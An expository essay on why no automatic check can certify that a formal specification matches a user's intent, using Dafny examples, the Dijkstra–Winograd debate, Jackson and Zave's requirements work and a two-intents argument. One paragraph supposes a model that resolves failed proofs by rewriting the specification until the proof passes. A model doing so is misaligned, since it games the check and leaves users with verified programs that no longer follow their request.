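# Why no automatic check can certify that a formal specification captures intent

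## What a verified program has been shown to do

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program meets its formal specification, which states what the program must do in a language with exact meaning. A separate program, the verifier, mechanically checks that the code meets the specification. If the check succeeds, the code behaves as required on every input the specification allows, including inputs nobody has tried. For decades the method stayed rare outside a few landmark projects, such as the compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4, because the proofs took experts years of work.

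Most programmers rely on testing instead. They run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), an article on turning informal requests into checkable specifications, notes that a test suite covers finitely many inputs while a proof covers all of them. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, a talk he wrote in 1988. He repeated a remark, already two decades old, that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

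Dijkstra also gave a small example of how one finite argument can cover an unlimited number of cases. Two opposite corner squares are removed from an eight-by-eight board, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. If the board is coloured like a chessboard, each domino must cover one white and one black square. The missing corners have the same colour, so the remaining white and black squares are unequal in number. This proves that the task is impossible without trying any placements. Similarly, a proof about a program is based on the program's text and doesn't require running it.

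The proof shows that the program satisfies the specification. It does not show whether the specification describes what the person who asked for the program wanted.

### Finding the shared elements of two lists

Suppose someone asks for a program to "find the shared elements of two lists". Its specification has two parts: a precondition, which the inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy whenever the inputs meet the precondition. This program needs no precondition because it should work on any two lists of whole numbers, but a program that returned the third item of a list would need the precondition that the list has at least three items.

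Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods*, had language models write both programs and specifications for simple requests of this kind. They used Dafny, a programming language with a verifier built in. For the shared-elements request, OpenAI's GPT-4 produced a postcondition with two clauses. In slightly simplified form:

```
method Shared(xs: seq<int>, ys: seq<int>) returns (out: seq<int>)
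  ensures forall e :: e in out ==> e in xs && e in ys
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |out| ==> out[i] != out[j]
```

The word `ensures` introduces a postcondition, and the arrow `==>` means "implies". The first clause requires every element of the output to occur in both inputs. The second requires that no two positions in the output hold the same number.

A natural program for the request goes through the first list and copies each number that occurs in the second list and is not already in the output. To verify this program, Dafny translates the code and its postcondition into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which searches for a case in which the formulas fail. If the solver establishes that no such case exists, the proof is complete. Because a loop can run any number of times, the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop.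 *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on machine-written proofs, explains that Dafny must establish that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass through the loop preserves it, and that it yields the postcondition when the loop ends. Here the invariant is that the numbers copied so far all occur in both lists and none repeats. It holds at the start because the output is empty, each pass preserves it because the program checks a number before copying it, and when the loop ends it is the same statement as the postcondition.

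Verifiers differ in how much of the proof they automate. Verus does for Rust roughly what Dafny does for programs in its own language. In Lean, a person or a model usually writes more of the proof, and Lean checks each step. A failed check in Dafny is less informative than a successful one, because a correct program can fail if its invariants are too weak.

If we replace the natural program with one that ignores both lists and always returns the empty list, the new program is useless but meets the specification. The empty list has no elements, so none can be missing from either input and no two positions can hold the same number. Both clauses therefore hold for every pair of lists. Dafny correctly accepts the program, with no gap in the proof and no bug in the verifier.

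*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) gives an example of a specification that allows more than the user intended. The lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10] share the numbers 4 and 5. For these inputs, GPT-4's postcondition allows the outputs [4, 5], [5, 4], [4], [5] and the empty list. Nobody who asked for the shared numbers would accept the last three. A person's intent is the behaviour they would accept, and a specification is weak if it allows anything else. The weakest is `ensures true`, which every program meets. The flaw in GPT-4's postcondition is much harder to see. Misu and colleagues labelled it "strong" when they reviewed the specifications by hand, and Lahiri found the flaw by testing the postcondition against deliberately altered outputs.

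Lahiri points out that changing one symbol fixes the specification. If `<==>` ("if and only if") replaces `==>`, a number must be in the output exactly when it is in both inputs. The empty list now fails, because 4 is in both inputs but not in the output. The natural program still passes, though its proof also needs the invariant that the output already contains every shared number from the part of the first list covered so far.

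| Output for [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10] | "Implies" | "If and only if" | "If and only if", in ascending order |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| [5, 4] | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| [4] | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| [] | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| [6] | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| [4, 4, 5] | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

The repaired postcondition still does not specify the order of the output. If two lists share *n* different numbers, it allows all *n*! arrangements of them. For five shared numbers, it allows 120 outputs. The original version allowed 326 because it also accepted every arrangement of every smaller selection.

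Whether those 120 outputs are a defect depends on what the person wants. Someone who only wants to know which customers appear on two mailing lists will accept any order, so for them the specification is faithful, because it allows exactly the intended behaviour. Lahiri's test also treats [5, 4] as acceptable. Someone who plans to print the result next to the first list, line by line, needs the first list's order, so for them the same specification is weak. Requiring ascending order would help neither person. It would make the specification over-strict for the first, since it would forbid outputs they would accept. The natural program would then fail verification, because it keeps the order of the first list, which may not be ascending.

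A check can ignore what the person wants and measure only how tightly a specification determines the output, but this matches intent only where the task has a single right output. *DafnyCert* (2026), a method for grading Dafny specifications, uses a check of this kind. It counts a specification as weak if two programs can both meet it and yet return different outputs for the same allowed input. By that standard the "if and only if" version is weak for everyone. *DafnyCert* states the single-output restriction itself, and also warns that a specification can determine the output completely and still be wrong.

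In a sample dialogue in Lahiri's 2026 article, a user asks for the shared elements of two lists and sees a proposed test in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user says no. A specification that kept repeats, in the order of the first list, would fix one output for every pair of inputs but would be wrong for this user whenever a shared number repeats. Another person, matching items on an invoice against items in a delivery, might want both 2s. For that person, GPT-4's no-repeats clause is the mistake, and the "if and only if" specification is both too weak and too strict, because it allows the wrong answer, [2], and forbids the right one, [2, 2].

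A precondition can also make a specification weak, however exact the postcondition, if it excludes inputs the person means to use. Suppose the specification required both input lists to be non-empty. The verifier would then check the program only for non-empty lists, and the proof would still hold if the program crashed or returned anything at all on an empty one. Some behaviour falls outside both the precondition and the postcondition. The shared-elements specification doesn't limit running time, so a program that took a week to compare two lists of ten numbers would meet it.

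### Verification and validation

Software engineers call the two questions in the example verification and validation. Verification is checking whether the code meets the specification, and validation is checking whether a program that meets it is what its users need. The engineer Barry Boehm phrased the questions as whether we are building the product right and whether we are building the right product. The textbook writers Pezze and Young give two reasons why the answers can differ. A specification describes one proposed solution to a problem, which may not achieve its goals, and the people who write specifications make mistakes.

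Dijkstra, one of the strongest advocates of proof, said in a 1988 talk that a program on its own is "no more than half a conjecture". For him, the specification was the other half, and the programmer's job was to turn the complete conjecture into a theorem. He wanted first-year students to learn programming this way, in a language that no computer on campus could run, so that they would not be tempted to test their programs.

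*Communications of the ACM* published the talk in December 1989 with replies from invited critics, as a debate titled *Teaching Computing Science* (Dijkstra, Parnas and colleagues, 1989). Terry Winograd, a computer scientist known for early work in artificial intelligence, objected that Dijkstra's picture of the job assumes someone else has already done the hard part, which is producing a formal specification suited to the task. Winograd tried to imagine a specification for an ordinary drawing program. Someone has to decide what should happen if the user drags the cursor out of the window halfway through drawing a rectangle, and logic does not determine the answer. Richard Karp, a theorist of algorithms, added that his colleague John Ousterhout, who built large systems, had found that many of their subtlest bugs came from the builders' own mistaken view of how the system should behave.

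In his closing reply, Dijkstra accepted that building systems involves more than deriving programs from specifications. He distinguished the "correctness problem" of how to design an engine that meets the specification from the "pleasantness problem" of whether such an engine is the one we would like to have. He described the specification as a "logical firewall" between the two. He thought the separation was useful because the problems call for entirely different techniques: symbol manipulation for correctness and, at least for the time being, psychology and experiment for pleasantness.

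So the strongest advocate of proof never offered it as a solution to the pleasantness problem. The always-empty program satisfies GPT-4's postcondition, which solves the correctness problem, but it fails on pleasantness, and a better verifier would not change that. Winograd's objection that most of the work lies on the pleasantness side is compatible with the firewall between the two problems.

### Proofs have become cheap

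In 1989, Karp thought the tedious detail in a correctness proof was more than people could bear, and called the prospects of producing such proofs automatically "rather bleak". For a long time he was nearly right. CompCert's proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post on the Dafny project's blog. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software more to the need to write proofs by hand than to any limit of the theory.

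That same paper reports giving Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, whole lemmas (the intermediate statements of a proof) without restricting how it wrote the proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced machine-written proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Karp's objection no longer holds, but Winograd's still does. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) states that generative AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce but has not by itself made them easier to trust.

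A proof checker can catch a language model's mistakes in a proof, but a verifier can't catch mistakes in the specification, because it has nothing to check the specification against. The software researcher Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that although language models often produce confident nonsense, this does little harm in a proof, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. He would therefore rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code. But Dafny accepts the "implies" postcondition as readily as the "if and only if" one, as long as the program meets it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification, say in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck is specification and modelling now that proofs are easier to produce.

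A person could write the specification and delegate the rest. *Djinnlang* (2026) proposes a language in which the programmer writes an unambiguous specification and a language model inside the compiler supplies the code. But models increasingly write the specifications as well. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that study an existing codebase, choose what to specify, write the specifications and prove them in Lean with almost no human labour. The agents produced more than 1,200 checked theorems on three real projects and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that Claude Code wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a Lean benchmark.

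These are useful results, and the autopilot's bugs were bugs regardless of who wrote the specification. The difficulty comes when one model's reading of a request determines the specification, the code and the proof. A model that takes "shared elements" to include repeats will write a postcondition that requires them, code that keeps them, and a valid proof that the code meets the postcondition. The user in Lahiri's dialogue, who wanted each number once, would receive a verified program that returns [2, 2].

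## What it means for a specification to capture intent

The proof was valid, so the user who wanted each shared number once and received [2, 2] has a complaint about the specification. To state that complaint exactly, we need something to compare the specification with. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the meaning of a request as the set of all input-output pairs that the user would accept. We call this set *I*, for intent. If the user does not mind the order, *I* contains two pairs for the input lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], one with the output [4, 5] and one with [5, 4].

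A specification also defines a set *S* of the pairs it allows. It is weak if *S* contains a pair outside *I*, over-strict if *S* omits a pair in *I*, and faithful if *S* = *I*. It can be both weak and over-strict, as the "if and only if" version is for the person matching an invoice against a delivery.

A precondition that excludes inputs the user cares about makes a specification weak, because *S* then contains every pair with those inputs. In their experiments, Dai and colleagues instead count a correct pair that the precondition excludes as one the specification wrongly rejects.

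Weakness is the more dangerous fault because a proof that a program meets its specification guarantees acceptable outputs only if the specification is not weak. If *S* contains a pair (*x*, *y*) outside *I*, and some program meets *S*, then changing that program only so that it returns *y* on input *x* produces a program that still meets *S* but that the user would reject. If *S* contains no such pair, every program that meets *S* is acceptable.

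Unlike a weak specification, an over-strict one can rule out correct programs. One of Dai and colleagues' examples is a task that asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. One candidate specification requires the output to be the last such position, without allowing −1. For a list in ascending order no output qualifies, so no program can meet the specification and the verifier will reject every attempt. Another candidate allows −1 for any list, including [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], where the right answer is 1 (counting positions from 0). A correct program meets this weak specification, but so does a program that always returns −1.

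A solver can often compare two formal specifications, since both have exact meanings. Dai and colleagues point out that it cannot compare a specification *S* with the user's intent *I*, because only the user knows *I*.

### "Sound" and "complete"

Research papers usually call these properties soundness and completeness, and they don't agree on which is which.

| Relation between the sets | Meaning | Dai and colleagues | Lahiri |
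|---|---|---|---|
| *S* ⊆ *I* | not weak | sound | complete |
| *I* ⊆ *S* | not over-strict | complete | sound |
| *S* = *I* | faithful | both | both |

"Sound" and "complete" can swap meanings from one paper to another. Lahiri describes GPT-4's shared-elements postcondition, which allows the empty list, as sound but incomplete. Dai and colleagues describe the specification that always allows −1, which has the same kind of defect, as complete but unsound. Both usages are reasonable. Lahiri's usage fits a view of the specification as a claim about correct behaviour, which is sound when it is true of everything correct. The other treats the specification as a source of behaviours, which is sound when it produces only intended ones. "Soundness" scores from different papers may therefore measure opposite things, and the terms "weak" and "over-strict" avoid this confusion.

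### Requests that do not settle the set

The definition assumes that there is one set *I*, but the wording of a request can allow two. Lahiri's example is "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person would keep a single copy of each number and expect [1, 2, 3, 4], while another would drop every number that occurs more than once and expect [1, 3, 4]. The two readings differ exactly when the list contains a repeat. A specification faithful to the first reading is both weak and over-strict for a user who meant the second.

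Dai and colleagues handle ambiguous requests by stipulating that *I* is the reading the user has in mind. This seems right where the user has one. The words of a request are then evidence about *I* but do not determine it, so two people can type the same sentence and need different programs.

A formal specification can fail to match the chosen reading of a request, even when an expert writes it. Lahiri offers a postcondition for "drop repeated numbers" to settle what "remove duplicates" means. It requires that every number in the result occur exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the input be in the result. These conditions correctly rule out [1, 2, 3, 4], but they allow [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate, because neither limits how often a number may occur in the result.

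Some users have no intended output in mind for certain inputs. Another benchmark task that Dai and colleagues discuss takes two words and asks whether the second, or any rotation of it, occurs inside the first. The description does not mention an empty second word. The reference solution returns True in that case, following the mathematical convention that the empty string occurs in every string. Some of the specifications a model wrote required False. The user may never have considered this case, and until they do, it is unclear whether either answer belongs in *I*.

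We can repair the definition by sorting pairs into those the user would accept, those they would reject and those they have not settled. A specification is weak if it allows a pair the user would reject, and over-strict if it forbids one they would accept. Several specifications can now be faithful, differing only on unsettled pairs. Indifference counts as acceptance, so if a user has thought about the empty word and does not mind which answer comes back, both pairs belong to *I*.

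When several people have a say, each has their own set, and the natural candidate for *I* is the overlap of those sets. If one person accepts the shared numbers in any order and another needs the order of the first list, a program that keeps the first list's order satisfies both. But the two readings of "remove duplicates" have no overlap for a list with a repeat, so no program can satisfy both someone who holds one reading and someone who holds the other. Angius, Primiero and Turner (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, class an inconsistent set of requirements as a mistake at the level of intention, which comes before any specification. Better drafting cannot fix such a mistake, so the people involved have to compromise or someone has to decide for them.

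A team may also want a guarantee about only one property, such as a proof that a program never crashes, and leave everything else to testing. The specification "never crashes" is faithful to the property they asked to have proved, though it is very weak compared with everything they want from the program. Lahiri regards partial specifications as a reasonable choice where reliability matters less or money is short. The danger is that someone later mistakes the proof of one property for a proof that the program does everything the team wants.

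### Requirements about the world

The pairs in *I* have so far contained a program's inputs and outputs, but people seldom want outputs for their own sake. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) distinguishes a requirement, which concerns the world where the software will operate, from a specification, which concerns the machine's behaviour at its interface with that world. Its example is software for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo entrance. The customer requires that nobody enters without paying and that anyone who has paid can enter.

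The software receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. It receives no signal when a visitor enters. For Jackson and Zave, a specification may mention only events that the machine shares with the world. It may constrain only events that the machine controls, and only in terms of what has already happened. "Entries never exceed payments" is therefore a requirement and not yet a specification, because the software cannot observe entries.

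Facts about the turnstile close the gap. Visitors have to push before they enter, the next visitor cannot push until the last one has entered, and nobody can push a locked barrier. If the software locks the barrier before pushes can outnumber coins, then:

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

The turnstile's construction guarantees the left-hand inequality, and the software guarantees the right-hand one. The requirement that paying visitors can enter is still needed because a permanently locked turnstile, which is as useless as the program that always returns the empty list, also keeps entries from exceeding payments.

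Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the general relation as *E*, *S* ⊢ *R*, where *E* is a set of assumptions about the environment, *S* is the specification and *R* is the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that *R* follows logically from *E* and *S* alone. Jackson's lift example shows how much *E* can contribute. A sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor switches off. Software that switches the motor off when the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough.

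Suppose a worn brake lets the car rise 12 inches. It stops 3.75 inches too high and passengers trip, although the software still meets its specification. The proof about the code remains valid, but *E* contains a false statement, and someone who knows lifts has to find it. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research, likewise finds that validating requirements depends heavily on knowledge of the field in which the software will be used.

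A formal requirement can also fail to capture intent because of how its terms are defined. Jackson and Zave define an entry as an event in which a visitor pushes the barrier all the way and so gets into the zoo. Under this definition, a visitor who jumps over the barrier without paying has not made an entry, so "entries never exceed payments" is still true. Jackson notes that terms such as "sale" mean different things to different speakers, and asks whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. Anyone writing a formal specification for an airline's software must assume some answer.

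It is also unclear how much of the world a requirement should cover. Jackson and Zave ask whether the zoo's requirement is about the turnstile, admitting visitors, or the zoo's profits. If it is about profits, the developers might recommend selling the land. Jackson and Zave have the developers write down which events the requirement is about and let the customer choose the requirement.

This complicates the claim that only the user knows *I*. A building's owner knows that the lift should stop level with the floor, but may not know which motor commands would achieve this. An engineer knows about the brake and the sensor. The acceptable behaviours at the interface depend on both kinds of knowledge, and perhaps nobody has all of it. Zave sums up the later work with Jackson by calling the environment "the only thing" that matters for requirements. For list-processing tasks, which make up much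 of the research on machine-written specifications, the environment adds little and the simple definition works well. It works less well for software that controls equipment or reacts to events, and Lahiri lists the meaning of a postcondition for such programs as an open problem.

### Who can be wrong about intent

Even if a customer has the right to choose the requirement, their intent could be what they have in mind now, what they would approve on reflection, or what they and the developers agreed to. Who can be mistaken about that intent depends on which of these it is.

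Angius and colleagues describe an intention as a cognitive state, outside the computer system, that supplies the criteria for judging a specification. On this view, the user cannot be wrong about what they intend, but they can choose misleading words or approve a formula that does not match what they have in mind. An engineer or a model can also misinterpret the user. The difficulty is that a request about lists applies to infinitely many inputs, and nobody has a view on each of them.

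If intent is what a person would approve on reflection, it covers inputs they have never considered, and they can be wrong about it. The user in Lahiri's dialogue might have insisted beforehand that "shared elements" was clear, and then said no on seeing [2, 2]. On the reflective account, [2, 2] was never acceptable and the test revealed this, whereas on the mental-state account the user may have had no intention about repeats until the test appeared. The weakness of the reflective account is that approval depends on the circumstances. A tired user, or one who has just read a persuasive defence of [2, 2], may accept a result they would reject the next morning, so whoever arranges the reflection has some influence over what counts as the user's intent.

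The word "specification" has long been used loosely, and Partridge and Galton (1995), in *The Specification of 'Specification'*, found no generally agreed meaning that survives close scrutiny. In *Computational Intention*, the philosopher of computer science Raymond Turner (2020) argues that something is a specification because people give it authority, which fits the idea of intent as agreement. For example, the greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both. This definition is mathematics by itself, and it becomes a specification when someone decides that a program must conform to it. If the two then disagree, the program has to change.

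The same definition can also serve as a theory. Suppose someone finds a program on a scrap of paper, runs it on a few inputs and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. If a later output does not fit, they will give up the guess and keep the program. The two cases have the same formula and program, and differ in which one people will revise.

Turner thinks that a client's requirements start out as a theory in this sense. Developers draft an account of what the client wants, test it in interviews and revise it until it is stable and everyone agrees on it. They then adopt it as the standard for the program. Turner borrows a phrase from Ludwig Wittgenstein to say that the theory has been "hardened into a rule".

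A client's intent can differ from the specification the parties agreed to. If intent were simply what they agreed to, any agreed formal specification would be faithful by definition, which would make faithfulness too easy to achieve. A client who later objected to an output that the text allows would be wrong about the intent. Angius and colleagues report that Turner himself calls this view an idealisation, because people do revise specifications when they turn out not to formalise correctly what clients intended. These revisions make sense only if intent is distinct from the agreed text. An agreement may settle who pays for the correction, but it doesn't make the program what the client intended.

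Reflective approval therefore seems the most useful standard for judging specifications, even though it depends on circumstances. It explains why clients and developers can both be wrong, and why a signed specification can still need correcting.

Turner's distinction is useful whichever account is right. A failed proof shows that the code and the specification do not match, and someone has to decide which to change. If a model always resolves such mismatches by rewriting the specification, the specification becomes a theory of the code. The proof will eventually succeed, but the specification will no longer govern what the program does.

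### Finite examples and general rules

Both the mental-state account and the reflective account have to explain how a finite person can fix an infinite set. Wittgenstein raised a similar problem about number series. If someone writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, the rule "add 2" gives 12 next, but infinitely many other rules produce the same five numbers and then continue differently.

Sultanescu and Miller's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) describes the version of the rule-following problem that the philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1982. In it, a person has only ever added numbers below 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum the person has done fits both meanings. The sceptic then asks what makes 125, rather than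 5, the right answer to 68 + 57. Pointing to a general rule the person learned at school does not help, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the rule in the same way.

The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what the person meant, whether in their behaviour, mind or social life (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kripke's Wittgenstein*). This conclusion would therefore undermine all three accounts of intent.

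One reply is that the person meant "plus" because they were disposed to answer 125 if asked. Kripke objected that some numbers are too large for anyone to have a disposition to add, and that what a person would say is not the same as what they ought to say. Defining intent as what the user would approve on reflection faces similar objections. No user can read through an output with a billion entries, and a user who overlooks a missing number will approve the wrong list. The reflection has to be idealised, and it is hard to say how far without assuming that we already know what the user meant.

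Kripke did not accept the sceptic's conclusion, which he called "insane and intolerable". Philosophers still disagree about how best to answer it. The conclusion is implausible for specifications because, if there were no facts about intent, no specification could be too weak, and the user who received [2, 2] would have no grounds for complaint.

Even without scepticism about meaning, a user's approval of ten examples does not settle what should happen on other inputs, because infinitely many sets of input-output pairs contain those ten and differ elsewhere. If none of the ten input lists has a repeat, the examples fit both readings of "remove duplicates". Adding [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] with the output [1, 3, 4] rules out "keep one copy", but the examples may still fit a rule that also drops every number above a million. A formal specification does not have this problem, because once the meaning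 of the language is fixed, the formula defines a single set for all inputs, though that set may not be the one the user meant.

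## The argument that no automatic check can certify a specification

A formal specification defines one set of input-output pairs, and the user's intent defines another. A program that compares them has the full specification but only evidence of the intent, such as the wording of the request, tests, existing code or documents. The argument against automatic certification is that this evidence may fit more than one intent.

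### Two intents and one verdict

Suppose a checker receives a specification *S* and evidence *E*, and then either accepts *S* as faithful or declines to. *E* may hold anything a computer can store, including approved tests, earlier versions of the program and the user's emails. An intent fits *E* if a user with that intent could have supplied exactly this evidence. The argument has four steps:

1. The checker's verdict depends only on *S* and *E*.
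2. Two different intents, *I*₁ and *I*₂, both fit *E*.
3. *S* is faithful to an intent only if it allows exactly the same pairs, so it cannot be faithful to both *I*₁ and *I*₂.
4. The checker gives the same verdict whichever intent the user has. If it accepts *S*, it is wrong for at least one of them.

A checker that never wrongly accepts a specification must therefore decline every specification whenever *E* leaves the intent open. Declining means only that the checker has not certified *S*, so it is not an error. If the checker had to answer yes or no to whether *S* is faithful, it could not avoid error. When *S* equals *I*₁, "yes" is wrong for a user who intends *I*₂, and "no" is wrong for a user who intends *I*₁. Randomizing the answer does not help, because a checker that accepts *S* with some probability accepts it with the same probability for both users.

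Suppose two users each type only "remove duplicates". The first wants to keep one copy of each number, and the second wants to drop every number that repeats. A model writes a specification that requires one copy of each number in the original order, and the checker accepts it. Both users receive a verified program that returns [1, 2, 3, 4] for the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The second user expected [1, 3, 4], so the program is wrong for that user despite its valid proof and accepted specification.

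More evidence helps only if it distinguishes the two readings, so even a million approved tests on lists without repeats would not show which one is intended. A test on a list with a repeat does distinguish them, but someone who knows which result is right has to approve it.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case like this in Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers from a central one called the controller. The request "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could mean duplicating the file on the remote computer, sending it there from the controller, or fetching it back to the controller. Councilman and colleagues meant the first. All six language models they tried wrote code that sent the file from the controller, perhaps because that is the default of Ansible's copy command. A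 checker given only the sentence could not determine which reading was intended, so any reading it accepted would be wrong for someone who meant another.

Councilman and colleagues describe intent as the set of programs the user would accept, and point out that a computer has no direct way to test whether a program belongs to that set. They conclude that the user must check the formal specification, and call this "a property of the problem" rather than a choice in their system's design. Lahiri makes the same claim using a term from software testing, writing that the user is the only oracle, or trusted source of right answers, for whether a specification is correct.

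The two-intents argument explains why they are mostly right, and it needs no premise about users. It applies whenever *E* lacks the information that would settle the intent, no matter who has that information. For a lift, an engineer who knows the brakes may have part of it. The argument also shows that Lahiri's claim is too strong in the cases where *E* contains everything a checker needs.

### What a checker can still establish

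Faithfulness is the hardest property to certify. A checker that cannot certify it may still establish a weaker property, depending on how *S* relates to all the intents that fit *E*.

| What the checker establishes | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *S* is faithful | only one intent fits *E*, and *S* equals it | a complete table of right answers |
| *S* is not weak | *S* lies inside every intent that fits *E* | shared numbers in the first list's order |
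| *S* is not over-strict | *S* contains every intent that fits *E* | `ensures true` |
| *S* is unfaithful | *S* equals no intent that fits *E* | a specification that forbids an approved output |

A complete table of right answers is possible when a program has few inputs. If it takes two yes-or-no inputs and has one right yes-or-no output for each combination, there are four combinations and 2⁴ = 16 possible intents. Each approved answer halves the number of possible intents, so four answers leave exactly one. A computer can then certify a specification by comparing it with the table.

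People can also settle the intent by agreement. Dewar (1996), in *Software Safety*, quotes a programmer who argued with the computer scientist David Gries about what correctness means. The programmer thought it useless to prove that a program meets its specification without good reason to believe that the specification expresses what the customer wants. Gries seemed to be imagining a customer who gives the developer a contract written as a formal specification. If the contract is the intent, a checker only has to compare *S* with the contract, and a solver can often do that.

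But an agreed specification can still be wrong. In a case that Dewar (1997) describes, the program may be correct "from some contractual point of view", but the customer's baggage system still fails. Automatic certification therefore works in Gries's case only as long as the customer accepts the written specification as binding.

For many purposes it is enough to know that *S* is not weak. The checker then doesn't have to know which intent the user has. It needs only:

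*S* ⊆ *I*₁ ∩ *I*₂

If the user may or may not need the shared elements of two lists in the first list's order, a specification that requires that order meets this condition but is too strict for a user who accepts any order.

This works only if the overlap contains at least one output for every input, and the two readings of "remove duplicates" don't meet that condition. A precondition excluding lists with repeats would make the specification possible to meet, but weak for both users.

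If a user does not mind which reading the program follows, a specification that requires one of them is over-strict but not weak. The checker would still need evidence that the user does not mind, and the request alone does not provide it.

It takes much less evidence to show that a specification is unfaithful. If a user has approved [1, 3, 4] as the result for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a specification that forbids this output is over-strict, whatever else we learn about the user's intent, unless the user withdraws the approval. Dijkstra's remark about testing programs therefore applies to specifications too. Automatic checks can show that a specification has faults, but they cannot show that it has none unless *E* settles the intent.

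### Validating one proxy with another

When information about intent is missing, developers usually compare the specification with a proxy, such as a test suite. Agreement is reassuring if the tests match the intent, but someone has to check that they do. A developer could run the tests on a reference program, but then that program needs checking. A language model could compare the program with the documentation, but someone would need a benchmark to measure the model's reliability.

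In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that shows where one of these chains ends. It measures how often a critic, a language model that judges whether a specification matches a request, reaches the right verdict. They assembled 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement and labelled each pair a match or a mismatch, so the critic's score is only as reliable as those labels.

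Of the 1,854 pairs labelled as matches, 1,029 contain a formal statement rewritten without changing its meaning. For the Dafny rewrites, the verifier proved that the new version is equivalent to the original, so the rewrite is faithful only if the original is. The other 825 matches are the originals, and their labels come from the source collections: 62 textbook programs with handwritten specifications, and a set of formalised competition problems. The mismatches come from edits intended to change the meaning of one side of a pair. For two kinds of edit, moving a number and loosening or tightening an inequality, the label is based on the assumption that the meaning changed. Amster and colleagues acknowledge that in rare cases it does not.

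This chain ends with people who wrote down a requirement and a formula and believed the two matched. That is a reasonable place to stop, and the labels may well be right nearly every time. Other chains never reach anyone who knows the intent. For example, if the same model writes the tests, the reference program and the specification, all three depend on how that model interpreted the request.

Dewar compares trying to prove a specification correct to Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but asks Achilles to add another premise to justify the step to the conclusion, then another to justify that step, and so on without end. Similarly, a proof that *S* matches a proxy always leaves open whether the proxy matches the intent.

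The regress repeats the two-intents argument. Even if we add the results of every validation to *E*, the checker still cannot certify *S* if two intents fit. Each validation can still make it much more likely that *S* is faithful, especially when the proxies have different origins and so are unlikely to share a mistake.

### Undecidability and cost

Some questions are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them in every case. The most famous is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Councilman and colleagues observe that a user's intent, treated as a set of programs, need not be decidable, and that there may not even be a program that could list its members. The two-intents argument holds even where every logical question is decidable, so the obstacle to automating certification does not depend on undecidability.

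The request "the lamp should be on when either switch is on" is ambiguous when both switches are on. Reading "either" as an ordinary "or" leaves the lamp on, while the wiring used on many staircases turns it off. The two switches have four combined positions, which allow 16 possible rules. A computer can compare any two rules instantly, but it can't tell from the sentence which one the user wants. Unlimited computing power would not help, because nothing the computer has been given determines the answer. This differs from the halting problem, where the program and its input determine the answer and the difficulty is computing it.

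Undecidability rules out a general method but not success in particular cases, as the computer scientist W. D. Maurer pointed out in a letter on program verification, one of Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Nobody can prove of every halting program that it halts, but that doesn't make it futile to try to prove it of one program. The two-intents argument, by contrast, applies even to a particular request. The words "remove duplicates" don't specify which of the two intents is meant, so no method can recover that choice from the words alone.

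Undecidability can matter even when the intent is settled. If *E* contains a reference specification that everyone accepts as the standard, certifying *S* means proving the two equivalent. No program can do this in every case if the specification language is sufficiently rich, though one may succeed in most cases that arise.

Cheaper proofs and computing do not remove the obstacle either. In 1979 Maurer estimated that proving a two-page program for writing cheques would cost about $10,000. Machine-written proofs have made such work far cheaper, and cheap computing makes it easier to run tests, compare formulas and search for inputs on which two readings differ. But a computer cannot determine which of the two readings of "remove duplicates" the user meant, however long it runs, until the user answers one question.

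### Earlier critiques of verification

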